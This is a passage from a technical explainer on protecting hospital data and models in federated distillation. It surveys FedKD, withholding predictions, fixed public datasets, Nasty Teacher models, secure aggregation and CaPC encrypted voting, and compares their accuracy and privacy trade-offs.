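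Sharing coarser outputs does little to prevent a model from being copied. Sattler and colleagues found that clients could learn well from one-bit labels given enough public images, and Gong and colleagues found that the precision of the logits had little effect on accuracy. A server can learn from the same labels, so rounding doesn't protect the model. Rounding is still a reasonable precaution for protecting patients because it reduces accuracy only slightly.

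### Sharing fewer predictions

Exchanging predictions only once reduces the number each client releases, from 50,000 to 5,000 in the example above. But distillation-based LiRA was most effective in the first round, so a single exchange can still expose patients.

Gong and colleagues used this approach in their scheme, FedKD (not the method of the same name that exchanges compressed gradients). Clients finish training, predict once on unlabelled public images and have no further contact with the server, which trains a central model. On CIFAR-10 with moderately skewed data, FedKD reached 80.98% accuracy, compared with 80.37% for FedMD with 100 rounds. With strong skew, FedKD reached 65.46% and FedMD reached 69.23%.

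They also tested FedKD on chest X-rays with five clients, each with 6,000 private images and access to 1,000 labelled public ones. They measured the average AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to an X-ray with a condition than to one without it:

| Training method | Positive cases spread evenly | Positive cases spread unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 83.67% | 77.21% |
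| FedKD | 85.81% | 80.90% |
| All data pooled | 85.88% | 81.07% |

A single exchange nearly matched pooling the data. However, only the central model learns from the hospitals' predictions, so the hospitals would need to receive its predictions to improve their own models. FedKD also weights each hospital by its number of records in each class, which gives the server the patient mix that label distribution inference is used to estimate.

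In Wan and colleagues' house-number test, unrelated public images made the client's own model as inaccurate as the copy. Unrelated images also don't reliably prevent membership inference. When Shi and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 public images with CIFAR-100, detection of training members under DS-FL hardly changed.

### Withholding predictions and controlling the public dataset

A cautious client could refuse to predict on public images that are also in its private data. Shi and colleagues tried two ways around this on nearly balanced CIFAR-10 data:

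- The server trains a copy on the client's other predictions and uses the copy's prediction for the missing image. This found 4.53% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%.
- The server asks for predictions on slightly altered versions of the image, made by adding random noise. This found 4.23%.

Without the defence, the same type of attack had found 20–22%. Withholding reduced detection considerably, but the rate was still more than four times that of random guessing. More carefully altered images might raise the detection rate further.

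If Hospital A withholds predictions for exactly the X-rays it trained on, the server can identify those X-rays from the missing predictions. The hospital should therefore withhold predictions for other images too. If it has 10 matches and also withholds predictions for 490 images chosen at random, only 2% of the missing predictions are for its own patients, but the server loses a tenth of the 5,000 predictions.

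A simpler protection is to agree on the public dataset in advance. The hospitals could approve a fixed list of images, remove any that match their own records and compare every file they receive with the list. The server would then be unable to add a suspected patient's X-ray, altered versions of it or images generated to probe a model. Checking the files takes little computation and need not affect accuracy, because the hospitals can still use all the images they would have used anyway.

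A fixed list doesn't stop the server from copying a model or inferring membership from predictions on ordinary public images that are related. Letting the hospitals choose each round's images at random wouldn't prevent label distribution inference either, because a server that knows the images' labels can wait for the predictions and then average an equal number from each class.

### Models that resist distillation

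An owner could also train a model that gives correct answers but teaches badly. The Nasty Teacher method, which Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, describe and attack, starts with an ordinary model and trains a second one with two goals. The second model should choose the correct class, and its probabilities should differ as much as possible from those of the first. With $p_n$ for the new model's probabilities, $p_t$ for the ordinary model's and $\omega$ for the strength of the defence, the loss is

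$$L = -\ln p_n(y) - \omega\, T^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_n \Vert p_t)$$

where the divergence uses probabilities at temperature $T$. The resulting model typically gives a few wrong classes nearly as high a score as the correct one. For a clear case of pneumonia, Hospital A might send the logits (6, 0, 5.5), which still rank pneumonia first but give "neither" a probability of 0.38.

Jandial and colleagues found two ways to learn from a Nasty Teacher. The first is to raise the temperature to about 50, which nearly evens out the probabilities, and then mix in the correct label. Hospital A's logits become (0.348, 0.308, 0.344), and an equal mixture with the correct label gives (0.674, 0.154, 0.172). Pneumonia is now clearly ahead, and the misleading peak has almost disappeared. The second is to train a sequence of models, each trained to differ from the one before, and average their outputs, which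 resembled the original model's predictions. The two methods improved learning by up to 68.63%.

The defence has a more basic problem in a federation, because Hospitals B and C are also supposed to learn from Hospital A's predictions, and the distorted scores would enter the consensus. If the partners know how to undo the distortion, the server can undo it too. If the distortion kept everyone from learning from Hospital A's model, it would prevent copying, but Hospital A would contribute nothing to the collaboration.

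### Hiding individual predictions from the server

Secure aggregation, which hides clients' weights behind pairwise masks that cancel in the sum, works for predictions too. For the X-ray with hospital logits of (4, 2, 0), (4, 0, 2) and (1, 4, 1), the server would learn only the total, (9, 6, 3), and the consensus, (3, 2, 1).

This takes away the server's main advantage over the other clients. The server can no longer train a copy on Hospital A's logits alone, compare them with those of other clients, or estimate Hospital A's patient mix separately. It can still copy the group's combined behaviour, which the consensus is meant to share. If the server cooperates with Hospital B, they can subtract Hospital B's logits from the total to get the sum for Hospitals A and C.

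Masking needs little extra computation and hardly lengthens the messages, though clients have to round their logits because masking works on whole numbers. Setting up the masks takes more work in a large federation because each pair of clients shares a mask, and the number of pairs grows from 3 with three hospitals to 4,950 with 100. Newer protocols reduce this work by letting each client share masks with only some of the others. The protocol also has to handle clients that drop out, because their masks would otherwise remain in the total. Capano and colleagues warn that a malicious server could falsely report a dropout to obtain a client's masks, and describe a second layer of masks that prevents this.

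Hiding the predictions also restricts how the server can combine them. It can calculate sums and averages, but it cannot take a median or discard suspicious clients, because these require the individual predictions. A faulty or hostile hospital that sent (1000, 0, 0) for every X-ray would be harder to identify.

Encryption protects the inputs to a calculation but not what its result reveals. Capano and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with differential privacy. Each client can add a small share of the noise before masking, so that only the total has enough noise to protect privacy. If the total noise needs a standard deviation of 40, each of 250 clients adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5. Without encryption, every client would need to add the full amount, and the total would be about 16 times as noisy. With only three hospitals, each would have to add noise with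 a standard deviation of about 23, so splitting the noise would help much less.

### Encrypted voting with CaPC

Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *CaPC Learning*, combine encrypted predictions with PATE's noisy votes. Their method, Confidential and Private Collaborative learning (CaPC), needs no public dataset. A hospital asks the others to label its own private X-rays, and they never see the images. A "privacy guardian", which must not cooperate secretly with any hospital, adds the noise. For each X-ray:

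1. The hospital that is asking encrypts the X-ray and sends it to the others.
2. Each of the others runs its model on the encrypted image and obtains encrypted logits that it cannot read.
3. Each pair of asking and answering hospitals uses a cryptographic protocol to turn the logits into a vote for one class, split into two random shares. Neither hospital can read the vote from its own share.
4. The answering hospitals send their shares to the guardian, which adds them up and adds noise.
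5. The guardian and the asking hospital jointly find the class with the most votes. Only the asking hospital learns the result.

The asking hospital then trains its model on its X-rays and the labels it received. No one sees an individual hospital's prediction, and the hospitals can use different architectures.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested CaPC with 50 parties on CIFAR-10, at an epsilon of 20, and with 250 parties on house numbers, at an epsilon of 2. Each party requesting labels could get about 550 before it used up the privacy budget. When all parties had the same architecture, accuracy rose by an average of 4.09 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.92 on house numbers. With three different architectures among the parties, it rose by an average of 2.64 points on house numbers. An epsilon of 20 gives almost no formal protection, so the house-number results are better evidence that parties can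 still learn something under strong privacy.

The number of parties matters a great deal:

| Parties (house numbers) | Gain in accuracy | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.62 points | 3.50 |
| 250 | 2.39 points | 2.60 |
| 400 | 3.87 points | 1.91 |

A larger vote stays accurate under more noise, so the parties get better labels with less privacy loss. The gains were also larger because the total amount of data was fixed, so with more parties each one had less data, started with a weaker model and had more to learn.

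Running a model on encrypted images took 100 to 1,000 times as long as running it normally. If an ordinary prediction takes a hundredth of a second, 550 encrypted ones would take 9 to 90 minutes, and the 50,000 in ten rounds of FedMD would take 14 to 139 hours. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used small networks with five to ten layers, and larger ones would take longer. The encryption software also revealed some details of each model's architecture, such as the type of activation function and whether the model used max-pooling, a common way of shrinking an image inside a network.

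Three hospitals are too few for CaPC in its basic form. Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest that each member of a small group could split its data and train several models to create virtual parties. With 200 records per model, Hospital A could train 30 models, Hospital B 15 and Hospital C 5, for a total of 50. Each model would be much weaker than one trained on all of its hospital's data, but the hospitals would use them only for voting and could keep their best models for diagnosing patients.
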